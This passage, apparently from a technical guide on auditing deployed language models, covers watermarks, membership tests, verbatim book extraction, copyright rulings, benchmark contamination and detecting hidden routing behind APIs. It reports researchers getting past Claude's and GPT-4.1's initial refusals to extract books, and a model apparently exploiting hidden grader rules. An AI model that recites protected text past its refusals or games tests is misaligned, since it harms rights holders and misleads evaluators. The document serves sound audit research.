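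The owner can use the count to calculate exactly how likely the result is to occur by chance. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a passage contains 28 green tokens where ordinary human writing would have about 9, and the probability of this happening by chance is 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. That figure is for recognising a passage written with the watermark. A model that was only trained on such passages carries a fainter trace, so the owner needs more of its output to detect it.

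Like a canary, a watermark must be in the text before the developer collects it. Watermarking is also more intrusive, because a language model has to reword the text, and a novelist may not want that. Zhang and colleagues report that detection works when as little as 5 per cent of the training text carries the watermark. But 5 per cent of the 4.6 trillion tokens used to train the largest OLMo model is 230 billion tokens, far more than any newspaper has published.

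For texts that were already public, Zhang and colleagues accept one further kind of evidence, the word-for-word reproduction of a long and distinctive passage.

### Membership without knowledge, and knowledge without membership

One way to test whether a text was in the training data is to quiz the model about it. *Pop Quiz Attack* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4 to write four multiple-choice questions about each text, and classifies the text as training data if the model under test gets at least two right. The average AUC across six models, including GPT-4o, was 0.87.

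The result depends on how the researchers prepared the experiment. They gathered texts from after the models' cutoffs and fine-tuned the models on half of them, so that fine-tuning was the main way for a model to learn the answers. In an ordinary corpus, the plot of a novel also appears in reviews and study guides. Authors who sued OpenAI cited ChatGPT's ability to summarise their books as evidence, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a model trained only on the books' Wikipedia pages could do the same. The threshold of two correct answers out of four is also low, because a model that guesses at random among four options reaches it 26 per cent of the time.

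In the opposite case, which is just as common, training on a text changes the model enough for a test to detect the text but not enough for a user to extract it in practice. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that their test scored highest for one small model and found that 713 had been in its training data. A user would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of reproducing even the easiest of those 713.

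A regulator who wants to protect the person at the private address will therefore learn more by asking the system for the address than by testing whether a web page was in the corpus. But the novelist's complaint is about what the developer did with her book, so she may have a case even if the model can't recall a line of it.

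## What does word-for-word recall of a text show?

In the regulator's audit, the model reproduced most of a page of the novel almost word for word. This is the strongest evidence about training data that an auditor can get from an API, because a model that had not been trained on the page would have almost no chance of producing it.

Suppose a model has never seen the novel but guesses well enough to give the correct next word a probability of one half every time. It would produce a particular 100-word passage with a probability of 0.5^100, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. In a million attempts, its chance of succeeding even once would be below 10⁻²⁴.

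Zhang and colleagues reject membership scores as proof but accept long recall, because they put its false positive rate at roughly |P|/|U| at most. Here |P| is the number of prompts the auditor might try, and |U| is the number of texts that could plausibly have followed them. An auditor can't use this formula to calculate a p-value, because it treats all of those texts as about equally likely beforehand and nobody can count them. But it does explain why recall is most convincing when the auditor tried few prompts and the passage could have continued in many other ways.

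### What to rule out first

The system may have looked the text up online. The auditor should turn web search off if the API allows it, and should try a control text that is on the open web but newer than the model's training data. If the system recites the control, it is probably looking text up.

The words may also have come from the prompt, so only words that the auditor did not supply count as recall. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model told to repeat a random string will repeat it, which is not evidence that it was trained on the string. The problem is harder to spot when an auditor pastes in a long extract that quotes later passages, or continues a conversation in which the text has already appeared.

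A model can complete a predictable passage without having seen it. After "1 2 3 4", almost any model will write "5 6 7 8". If a model gives each next word of a standard rental clause a probability of 0.98, it will produce 100 words of the clause 13 per cent of the time, even if it never saw that contract. The auditor can check for this with an open model such as OLMo, whose training data anyone can search. If OLMo completes the passage and its training data does not contain it, the passage is too predictable to be evidence that the audited model saw it.

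The hardest of these problems for the novelist is that other sources may quote the book widely. The model may have learned a famous first page from reviews or study guides, so a passage from the middle of the book that no website quotes is a better test. Recall of several chapters would be hard to explain by quotation, but it still would not show whether the developer bought the book, scanned it or collected a pirated copy.

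### Extracting whole books

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a book four commercial models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3) would recite. The experiments ran from mid-August to mid-September 2025. The researchers gave each model a short passage from the opening of a book and asked for the exact continuation. If the reply was roughly right, they asked the model to keep going, sometimes hundreds of times, without supplying any more of the book.

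Gemini and Grok complied, but the researchers had to get around initial refusals from Claude and GPT-4.1. This does not weaken the evidence about training, because getting around a refusal doesn't give the model any of the book's words. GPT-4.1 needed more than 5,000 attempts for one book, but 5,000 attempts would raise a 10⁻³⁰ probability of producing the text by chance to only about 5 × 10⁻²⁷.

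A long recitation is rarely perfect, so the researchers needed a measure that tolerates small slips without counting chance resemblances. Their software first finds runs of identical words that occur in the same order in the book and in the output. It joins runs that are no more than two words apart and discards any result shorter than 20 words. It then joins what remains across gaps of up to ten words and discards anything shorter than 100. Near-verbatim recall is

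nv-recall = matching words in the remaining blocks / words in the book.

Suppose a model reproduces 60 words of an 80,000-word book, gets one wrong, reproduces another 50, then departs from the text and later reproduces 40 more. The software counts the first two runs as one block of 110 matching words and drops the run of 40. The nv-recall is therefore 110/80,000, or 0.14 per cent.

These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

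| Model | Refused at first | nv-recall | Longest block | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8 per cent | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8 per cent | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3 per cent | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0 per cent | 821 words | $1.37 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, chose the settings that produced the most text, and mostly reported the best run, so the table does not rank the models by how much they memorise.

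GPT-4.1's 4.0 per cent amounts to about 3,200 words, including one block of 821. This is nearly as conclusive as Claude's 95.8 per cent in showing that the text was in the training corpus. The percentage matters more to a publisher who wants to know whether readers could get the book from the model for free. Ahmed and colleagues claim only that the recovered passages were in the training data, except in four cases where they make the claim about the whole book. All four are from Claude, which also recited at least 94 per cent of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*.

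Most of the other experiments recovered 10 per cent of the book or less. The researchers tried 13 books, and picked most of them because an earlier study found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised them heavily. An auditor who tests an ordinary novel should therefore expect to recover less.

The researchers also tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four models. None of the models could continue its opening, as expected for a book they had not seen. The test stopped there, so this control never reached the scoring stage. GPT-4.1's attempt at *A Game of Thrones* is better evidence that the scoring is strict. The model wrote scenes with the right characters and events but in different words. It produced no block of 100 matching words, so its nv-recall was zero.

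### What a failure to recall means

None of the four models could continue the opening of *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel, which was also the result for the control. But the novel is in Books3, which Ahmed and colleagues count among the common sources of training data, so the models may well have seen it. A failure to recite a book therefore doesn't show that a model never saw it.

A model that has memorised a text may still not produce it for a given prompt. In Ahmed and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-4.1 always refused to continue after the first chapter. They recovered more text when they started again from the first sentence of each chapter and retried after refusals. They call their results a "loose lower bound" on how much of these books the models had memorised.

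Recall can also disappear over time. In its 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI, the New York Times submitted 100 articles as examples of text that GPT-4 had memorised, many of them with near-exact output. Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, prompted GPT-4 with the article openings from that exhibit and found that by May 2024 it no longer reproduced the articles exactly. They suspect that further training or an output filter caused the change. An auditor who gets a model to recite a text should save the full exchange with the date and model version, because later auditors may not be able to reproduce it.

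### Guessing the missing word

Ravichander and colleagues developed a test for models that won't recite. They hide one word of a passage and ask the model to fill the gap. Most words are useless for this, because the context gives them away. The test uses only words with high surprisal, defined as

I(w) = −log P(w | context).

With logarithms to base 2, a word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of about 10 bits. In one example, two people sit still "with our radar humming". Few readers would guess "radar" if it were missing, so a model that fills it in has probably seen the sentence.

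Even if the API showed these probabilities, those from the model under test would be unsuitable, because it gives a high probability to words it has memorised. The researchers instead use probabilities from BERT, an old language model with only 110 million parameters, because small models memorise much less. Alternatively, they count how many other words BERT rates as more likely. In some experiments, they also have small chat models try to fill the gaps, and they discard any word that those models can guess. They flag a passage of fiction as memorised if the model under test restores at least two of the hidden words.

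The test used about 8,000 book excerpts, roughly half from popular titles presumed to be in the training data and half from books published in 2023, after the models' cutoffs. With words that BERT found improbable, the test identified 62 per cent of the popular excerpts on GPT-4, and 82 per cent of the excerpts it flagged were from popular titles. Comparing GPT-4's continuations with the real text identified about as many, but only 57 per cent of the excerpts flagged that way were from popular titles.

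The 82 per cent figure depends on half the excerpts having come from the training data. The published figures imply a false positive rate of about 14 per cent. At that rate, if only one excerpt in ten came from the training data, about a third of the flags would be right. Restoring two words is also much weaker evidence that a model was trained on a text than reciting a page of it.

The test also needs a large model. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 restored about seven times as many words as the 7-billion-parameter version. The test detected 12 per cent of the popular excerpts on GPT-3.5 and 8.5 per cent on Llama 2 70B.

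For the New York Times articles, Ravichander and colleagues used 100 CNN articles from 2023 as the comparison. These counts follow from their results for GPT-4:

| Test | New York Times articles flagged | CNN articles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing continuations | 50 | 57 |
| Hidden words with many likelier alternatives | 44 | 24 |
| The same, without words that small models could guess | 14 | 6 |

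The hidden-word test detected something that GPT-4 no longer reproduced word for word. But the two groups of articles came from different publishers and dates, so training may not explain the whole difference in results, as with the membership benchmarks.

The method assumes that a word BERT finds hard to predict would also be hard for a much larger model that had not been trained on the passage. This is doubtful, because GPT-4 encodes far more information than BERT about chemistry, current events and the plots of novels. When the researchers hid a word in the science question "Which of these is produced during [MASK]?", GPT-4 correctly supplied "photosynthesis". They cite this as a sign that GPT-4 had been trained on the question, but a good pupil might have made the same guess. Character names, which produced some of the best results on fiction, have a similar weakness, because a model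 could learn a famous novel's characters from reviews and then work out which name fits the gap.

A model can restore some hidden words by guessing, even in a text it hasn't seen. In one experiment, GPT-3.5 restored 17 per cent of the hidden words in a set of difficult science questions released after its cutoff, which it had presumably never seen. The figure fell to 7 per cent when the researchers discarded words that a small chat model could guess. After they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the questions, the two figures rose to 90 and 85 per cent. If an auditor hides ten words in a passage and the model has a 17 per cent chance of guessing each one, it will get at least two right about half the time. With a 7 per cent chance, it will do so about one time in six. An auditor should therefore measure the guessing rate on similar texts that the model can't have seen, and use it to decide how many restored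 words are needed to flag a passage.

### Reciting a random string

A model has almost no chance of guessing a long random string. Some benchmark makers put the same random string, called a canary, in every file of their benchmark (a standard set of test questions) so that developers can find the files and exclude them from training. A string of 32 hexadecimal digits has 16^32, or about 3 × 10^38, possible values. If a model recites the canary without a search tool and without seeing it in the prompt, the string was almost certainly in the training corpus.

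A model can recite a benchmark's canary string without having seen the test questions. Unlike the newspaper's hidden canary, a benchmark's canary is public, so people can copy it into papers, forum posts and the code of filters that look for it. A recitation shows that at least one document containing the string got into the training corpus, so any filter for that string was incomplete. The auditor has to test separately whether the model saw the questions.

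As with the newspaper's canary, a failure to recite the string does not show that the benchmark was absent. The corpus may also contain a copy of the questions that someone reposted without the string.

### Recall as evidence in court

In two American copyright cases decided in 2025, against Anthropic and Meta, the judges held that training a model on copyrighted books can be fair use, within limits. Both noted that the plaintiffs had presented no compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their books. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the models may still have memorised some of the text.

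In November 2025, the Regional Court in Munich ruled largely in favour of GEMA, which manages the rights of songwriters and composers and had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, simply asking for a song's lyrics by title could make ChatGPT reproduce large parts of them almost exactly. Some replies included invented lines, mostly at the beginning or end, but the court still found the songs recognisable. According to the headnotes to the judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), a court can establish memorisation by comparing the original work with the output of a simple prompt. PwC's *LG München* explains that the judges ruled out coincidence because of the length and complexity of the lyrics.

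Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, so the recitations did not have to prove it. They served as evidence that the lyrics were still in the model, and the court treated their presence there as a copy under German law. An auditor who cites the case as a precedent for proving that a text was in the training data would be overstating what it showed.

The wording of the prompts mattered for liability. According to a further headnote published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), the Bavarian state's legal database, responsibility for an output can pass to a user who provokes it, but simple prompts do not have this effect. A recitation obtained by pushing a model past its refusals is equally good evidence of training, but it might count for less in a dispute over liability. The auditor should therefore try the plainest request first and record every prompt.

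The same chamber ruled for GEMA again on 31 July 2026, this time against the music generator Suno. DATEV's *Urteil GEMA gegen SUNO* reports that GEMA entered each song's original lyrics, title and style, but nothing about its melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. Any matching words would have come from the prompt, and GEMA's claim concerned only the music. Suno argued that the detailed prompts narrowed the range of possible outputs, and that general patterns learned in training explained any similarity. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, Suno was arguing that |U| was small. The court still found that the model had memorised the music. Here too, there was evidence about training besides recall, since the songs were in Suno's training set.

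Neither ruling is final. OpenAI's appeal is pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich (HLC, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*), and Suno has announced that it will appeal. OpenAI argues that its models learn statistical relationships and do not store copies that anyone can simply retrieve (Deutschlandfunk, *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten*, 2026). In November 2025, the High Court in London accepted a similar argument about an image generator, holding that the weights of Stable Diffusion represented learned patterns and did not store Getty Images' photographs (Mondaq, *AI And Copyright*).

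## How can an auditor tell whether the model had already seen the test?

Test questions are on the web too, often next to their answers, so a model can memorise them as it can song lyrics. Suppose the regulator also wants to know how well the model understands laboratory biology, and the auditor gives it 500 questions from a public test. The score is useful only if those questions represent the field. A model that has memorised the answers may score well even if it knows little else about laboratory biology.

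If a model has memorised a share c of the questions and knows a share K of the rest, its score is c + (1 − c)K. A model that has memorised 40 per cent of the questions and knows half of the rest therefore scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 70 per cent. The memorised answers are still expressed knowledge, since the model can give them, but the auditor can't infer from them how the model would do on other questions in the field.

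*A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) defines contamination as any leak that hints at the correct answer to at least one test question. This includes a paraphrase of a question and its answer, or a multiple-choice version of an open question. Test questions without their answers generally do not count. For a knowledge audit, a biology textbook should not count either, even if it contains every fact in the test, because the auditor wants to measure what the model learned from such books.

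Training on similar questions is harder to classify than training on the test itself. Palavalli and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, extra training on either a test or similar material from outside it. The similar material often helped as much as the test did, so a developer may be able to raise a score without using any of the test questions.

The effect of contamination can also fade and then return. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), small Qwen models gained from seeing test questions but lost the advantage as ordinary training continued. After post-training, the later stage that prepares a model for particular tasks, the contaminated models were ahead again by more than 2 percentage points in almost every comparison.

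### Eight assumptions about text a model has seen

An auditor who can search the training corpus can look for the test questions directly. Other methods rely on an assumption about how a model treats text from its training data. Fu and colleagues found eight such assumptions in the papers they reviewed.

| Assumption about text in the training data | Access needed | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
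| The model gives it a high probability | Grey-box | Simple or common text also gets a high probability |
| The model gives it a much higher probability than a similar text it has not seen | Grey-box | The similar text may just contain rarer words |
| The model gives it a much higher probability than another model that has not seen it | Grey-box, usually for both models | Results are close to guessing in many subject areas |
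| The model can continue it word for word | Black-box | Recall usually requires repeated exposure |
| The model can fill in a hidden name, date or other key detail | Black-box | The model may work out the detail from context |
| The model's continuations vary little from sample to sample | Black-box | Multiple-choice answers vary little anyway |
| The model can write out test questions when it gets only the test's name and format | Black-box | The model may not connect the questions with the name |
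| The model does much better on the original questions than on altered ones | Black-box | The altered questions may be harder |

Fu and colleagues conclude from their own experiments and earlier research that six of the eight assumptions can fail. They did not test the other two, the hidden detail and the altered questions, because both depend on very specific requirements. The failures in the table for those two come from other work.

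The experiments tested whether high probability, word-for-word recall and low variation reveal that a model has trained on a text. For each dataset, they compared up to 1,000 texts that a model had trained on with up to 1,000 that it had not, using 12 measures. For data from the main training runs of Pythia and OLMo models, the average AUC for each dataset was between 0.49 and 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

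Results on fine-tuning data varied widely. For BioMistral-NLU, a medical model fine-tuned for two passes over its data, perplexity over the first 200 tokens of each text had an AUC of 0.994 on one dataset but only 0.589 on another. An auditor may therefore be able to detect a test that a developer used for fine-tuning, but failing to detect it is only weak evidence that the developer didn't use it. All 12 measures use token probabilities, although an auditor could also study recall and variation by sampling text.

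### The order of the questions

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, use the order in which a test's makers published its questions. A model that trained on the file may have learned that order along with the questions. The basic test has four steps:

1. The auditor joins the questions in their published order into one long text and gets its log-probability from the model.
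2. The auditor shuffles the questions at random, gets the log-probability of the new text, and repeats this m times.
3. The auditor counts how many of the shuffled versions are more probable than the published one. Call this number k.
4. The p-value is (k + 1)/(m + 1).

If the published order is more probable than each of 999 shuffles, k is 0 and the p-value is 1/1,000. The reasoning is the same as for the newspaper's canary, because the published order is just one more shuffle if the model has never seen the file. Unlike a canary, this method can work on a test that is already public.

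The method requires token probabilities because the probability of a file of several hundred questions is far too small to estimate by sampling. The API has to return probabilities for text the auditor supplies, not only for text the model generates.

The order of the questions must also carry no meaning. If they are numbered or run from easy to hard, any model will assign the published order a higher probability, and the test will flag models that never trained on the file. Oren and colleagues suspected this problem in 14 of the 57 files of MMLU, a popular collection of exam questions, because their test had flagged those files for GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, or for BioMedLM, which trained only on medical publications. An auditor can use models like these to check whether the order is neutral. Test makers could prevent the problem by shuffling their questions before publication and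 stating that they did so.

A second version of the test can produce much smaller p-values. The auditor divides the file into, say, 50 blocks and shuffles the questions only within each block. For each block, the auditor subtracts the average log-probability of the shuffled orders from the log-probability of the published order. The auditor then uses a t-test to check whether the average of the 50 differences is above zero. The published order only has to beat the average shuffle consistently across blocks, rather than beat nearly every shuffle.

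Oren and colleagues tried both versions on a 1.4-billion-parameter model that they had trained on ten test sets, most of them with about 1,000 questions or fewer. Both versions detected all seven test sets that appeared at least ten times in the training data and missed the three that appeared only once. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies. For one of the seven detected test sets, the version with blocks gave a p-value of 2 × 10⁻¹¹, which the basic version would need around 10¹¹ shuffles to reach.

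Oren and colleagues then tested four open models on eight public tests. Apart from weak signs for MMLU, the only low p-value was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on a set of school science questions. They treat this result with caution, since the chance of getting at least one p-value that low by luck in about 30 comparisons is 3 per cent. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) used the method on other open models of about 7 billion parameters and flagged all but one. Before accepting that result, an auditor should run the same files through a model trained before they were published.

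The order test can detect only copies that keep the original order. If the developer shuffled the questions before training or used paraphrases, the order test may find nothing, even if the model memorised many answers.

### Does an example from the same test help?

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) describes CoDeC, a method that does not depend on the order of the questions. For each question, the auditor measures the average log-likelihood the model assigns to its text, then puts another question from the same test in front and measures again. The added question usually makes the text more predictable if the test is unfamiliar, but it helps little and may disrupt recall if the model has memorised the test. The CoDeC score is the percentage of questions whose log-likelihood falls.

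On models with public training data, CoDeC separated datasets the models had seen from those they had not with an AUC of 0.999, while three older methods scored between 0.76 and 0.90. This comparison has the same weakness as the Wikipedia benchmarks for membership inference, because the unseen datasets were all newer than the models' training data. The fine-tuning experiments provide better evidence because the researchers controlled what the models saw. Fine-tuning a model on a dataset raised its score for that dataset above 90 per cent.

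However, fine-tuning on some MMLU questions also produced high CoDeC scores for MMLU questions the model had not seen. CoDeC therefore seems to measure familiarity with a type of text, and Zawalski and colleagues say a high score does not prove that the dataset was in the corpus. Most unseen datasets scored below 20 per cent, but some scored as high as 60 per cent. The researchers treat a score above 80 per cent as a warning sign and recommend comparing several models on the same test.

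CoDeC can give a stable score from only 100 questions, but, like the order test, it needs token probabilities for text the auditor supplies.

### Recall of test questions

An auditor who sees only a model's text can check whether the model recites the test. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave a few solved examples and one test question to four open base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. They let each model keep writing after its answer, and some wrote out other questions from the same test with the correct answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the question, any options and the answer all matched the original, ignoring capitalization and spacing.

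Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 per cent of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 85 per cent of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. It copied the misspelling "examble" from one problem. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9 per cent of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA. Marking every leaked question as wrong lowered ERNIE's average score on 20 tests from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last among four models. The lower score probably understates ERNIE's knowledge, because it might have answered some of the leaked questions correctly without having seen them.

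Even an exact match needs checking. All four models reproduced between 12 and 15 per cent of the WinoGrande test, but its questions come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model given one question can write the other without having trained on it.

An auditor may not be able to repeat the experiment on a commercial assistant, because Qin and colleagues switched off the signals that normally end an answer, and an API may not allow this. As with books, a model that fails to recite the test may still have seen it.

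Other methods don't require a full recitation. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reconstruct missing parts of test questions. The models succeeded far less often on newly generated questions than on established tests. They still guessed some missing options in the new questions, possibly because the options followed a pattern.

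In *Data Contamination Quiz*, Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) ask the model to pick the exact wording of a test question from a list that also contains three versions reworded with synonyms and a "none of these" option. Models often favour certain answer letters, so the researchers first run the quiz without the original wording to find the letters the model picks least often, then put the original under those letters. This controls for letter preference, but the model may still pick the original because it reads better than the machine-written versions.

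### Altered questions

A model that understands a subject should be able to handle a changed version of a question. Qin and colleagues tested whether current models can do this, using two sets of programming tasks. DeepSWE contains 113 tasks that, according to Epoch AI, were written from scratch to limit contamination. MaxxBench changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 of these tasks.

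| Model | Original tasks solved | Altered tasks solved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8 per cent | 62.5 per cent | 13.3 points |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 83.8 per cent | 68.0 per cent | 15.8 points |

Qin and colleagues suggest that the models may have overfitted to the original tasks. But the two drops are almost the same size, as one would also expect if the altered tasks were simply harder.

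Qin and colleagues found more specific evidence against Kimi-K3.1-Pro in Terminal-Bench, another set of computer tasks, which grades results using rules hidden from the model. In 9 of 63 cases, the model stated hidden rules while solving the task, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. One task asked for a harmony in the style of Bach, and when the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it included the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checked. A model that knew music theory might have guessed these. In an earlier report that Qin and colleagues cite, Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, and the model kept following the old rule, which is harder to explain by guessing.

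The most informative alterations to a test question change the correct answer but keep the wording almost the same. A model that knows the subject should give the new answer, while one that has only memorised the question is likely to give the old one. An auditor can then count how many of the wrong answers match the original answer key.

Paraphrasing a test question can change its difficulty even though the answer stays the same. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared models' scores on original and paraphrased questions. On the HellaSwag test, even models that had not been deliberately contaminated scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases. Xiao and Cheng therefore subtracted a clean reference model's drop from each model's drop. The corrected method flagged six of the eight models that researchers had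 fine-tuned on the original test questions, and neither of the two trained only on the legitimate practice questions.

Comparing scores on the original test questions with scores on paraphrases of them flagged none of the eight models that had trained on the paraphrases, because these models did no better on the originals. A comparison with newly written questions did reveal the contamination, since the models scored an average of 33 points higher on the paraphrases than on the new questions.

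Ranking 47 public models by paraphrased questions instead of the originals changed their order little (the two rankings had a correlation of 0.997). Xiao and Cheng infer that contamination was mostly similar across models. Many of those models are now several generations old, and ERNIE's fall from first to last shows that rankings can change. A regulator who asks how much one model knows needs an accurate score, which even a reliable ranking doesn't provide.

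### New and private questions

A model can't have trained on questions written after its training ended. The model's release date is a safer dividing line than its stated knowledge cutoff, provided that the auditor switches off web search and the provider has not updated the model since release. The cutoff usually applies to the main training run, and the developer can add later material during post-training. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) gives the example of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which had a stated cutoff of January 2025 but came out in February 2026, so its training data could have included an exam from July 2025.

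Older and newer questions may also differ in difficulty. *MathArena* (2025) used human results to adjust for this when comparing models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 versions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. If human competitors at a given percentile scored higher in 2024, a model should too. Many models exceeded their expected 2024 scores, often by 10 to 20 per cent, and one did so by about 40 per cent.

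*AlgoBench* (2026) compares GPT-4o's scores on older and newer programming problems, and on altered versions of both. GPT-4o solved 82.4 per cent of the original problems from 2020 and 63.8 per cent of those from 2024, a drop of 18.6 points. On the altered versions, it scored 44.2 and 40.7 per cent, a drop of 3.5 points. The older problems were therefore probably not much easier, and familiarity is a better explanation for most of the drop on the originals. But GPT-4o also scored 23.1 points lower on the altered 2024 problems than on the originals, which it had had less chance to see. Part of that gap may exist because the alterations made the problems harder.

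Some comparisons find no advantage for older material. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) tested whether AI agents could rediscover published research findings. Within difficulty groups, neither GPT-5 nor o4-mini did consistently better on findings published before its training cutoff. The agent using o4-mini scored 64.6 on easy tasks from before the cutoff and 42.1 on later ones, but it did better on the later tasks in the medium and hard groups. The benchmark had only 40 tasks, too few to rule out a modest effect.

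A knowledge audit should use new questions about old facts. *LiveMedBench* (2026) found that 32 of 38 models scored lower on medical cases published after their cutoffs than on the full set of cases. Contamination could have raised the scores on older cases, but a lack of recent medical knowledge could also explain the gap. The auditor in the biology example can avoid this ambiguity by writing new questions about facts that have been in textbooks for ten years. The auditor should search the web for each question before using it, although a search can miss copies. *BenchMarker* (2026) automates this check with Google and GPT-5. It was right about 86 per cent of the questions it flagged as online, but it missed many others.

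Keeping the questions private prevents them from reaching the corpus through the web, but the auditor still has to send them to the provider's servers. TecnoAndroid's *MiniMax M3.1 Flash sotto accusa* reports an online commentator's suspicion that the Chinese company MiniMax collected questions this way while the firm Artificial Analysis was testing an earlier model. Only about 600 of the test's roughly 6,000 questions are public. The commentator changed a public question so that its answer was different, and MiniMax's new model reportedly gave the old answer while the other models got it right. The suspicion is unproven, and a public question can't show whether the company had the private ones.

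An auditor can limit the risk by using each private question only once per provider and keeping some in reserve. But *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) identifies at least five types of contamination and finds that a private test set addresses only one of them.

### What an eight-point gap means

Suppose the model answers 82 per cent of the 500 public biology questions correctly, and 74 per cent of 500 new ones. The standard error of the difference is the square root of 0.82 × 0.18/500 + 0.74 × 0.26/500, or 0.026. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 5.1 points, so the 95 per cent interval for the 8-point gap runs from about 3 to 13 points, which makes chance alone an unlikely explanation.

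If the new questions are no harder than the public ones, contamination could explain the gap. Setting K to 0.74 in the earlier formula gives c + (1 − c) × 0.74 = 0.82, so c = 0.31. The model would have had to memorise about 31 per cent of the public questions, including some it would have got right anyway.

To check the difficulty, the auditor needs scores on both sets from people, or from a reference model that has seen neither. Suppose a reference model gets 60 per cent on the public questions and 55 per cent on the new ones. Difficulty then accounts for 5 of the 8 points, leaving 3. The reference scores also have sampling error, and if the errors are independent, the margin grows to 8 points. The remaining gap could therefore be anywhere from −5 to 11 points, which is no longer evidence of contamination. (Both models answer the same questions, so an analysis question by question would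 usually narrow the interval.)

The auditor needs to explain the gap between the two scores only if the audit makes a claim about the training data. If the new questions are a fair sample of the field, the model's score on them, 74 per cent, is the best estimate of what it knows, whatever the reason for its higher score on the public test.

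## Which system is answering behind the API?

The auditor's score of 74 per cent on new biology questions measures the whole deployed system, not just the model. A search tool, the provider's instructions or a second model may have supplied some of the answers, and a filter may have removed others.

As with the private address, it sometimes doesn't matter where an answer came from. But if the audit report makes a claim about a named model, or if other companies will run that model without the same tools and filters, the auditor has to separate the model from the rest of the system as far as the API allows.

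### Tools, instructions and filters

Many APIs let the caller turn web search off, so the auditor should run the test both ways. A fact that appears only with search on probably came from the web. If a fact also appears with search off, it probably came from the weights, but the auditor can't see whether the setting actually disabled search.

To check whether a system searches the web even with search off, an auditor can publish a harmless invented fact on a new web page, wait until search engines list it, and ask the system about it. A correct answer shows that the system looked it up. A wrong answer is only weak evidence that it has no search tool, because the tool may have missed the page. The auditor can also ask about facts that are not on the web, such as an entry in an old printed directory. If the system gets a hard-to-guess detail right, the detail probably came from the model's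 weights, although the provider might have licensed a private database that contains the directory.

Providers also put their own instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's text. These can supply facts as well as rules, and they can change overnight. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents that year in which users of X received answers from Grok under an altered system prompt. At the time, two were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update.

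An auditor can look for the effect of such instructions by putting the same questions to the developer's chat app, its API and any cloud platform that sells the same model. If the API gives the address but the app doesn't, the cause is probably something outside the model, such as an instruction or a filter. If none of them gives it, the auditor still can't tell whether the refusal comes from the model itself or from an instruction or filter they share.

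To test for a filter, the auditor can put an invented address in the prompt and ask the system to repeat it. Any current model can copy a line of text, so a refusal or an empty reply means something is suppressing addresses. The cause could be a filter or the model's own training. The test doesn't show whether the model has memorized the real address.

### When only some requests go to another model

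A provider may send part of its traffic to a different model, for example to save money at busy times. Suppose 10 per cent of requests go to an older model that readily gives the private address, while the main model never does. If the provider picks those requests at random, there is a 12 per cent chance (0.9^20) that 20 queries will all miss the older model. The auditor needs 29 queries to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

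The calculation fails if the provider doesn't choose a model at random for each query. If it assigns whole accounts to one model or the other, 20 queries from one account amount to a single draw, with a 90 per cent chance of missing the older model. If it diverts only questions about biology, questions about addresses will never reveal the diversion. The auditor should therefore spread the queries over several accounts, days and times of day, and test for diversion using the kinds of question the audit is about.

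Accidental faults can also affect part of a system's traffic. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. The company's incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), says one of them affected Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests were affected at the peak. An auditor who tested Sonnet 4 during that period could have blamed the model for faults in the infrastructure serving it.

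### Comparing the outputs of two endpoints

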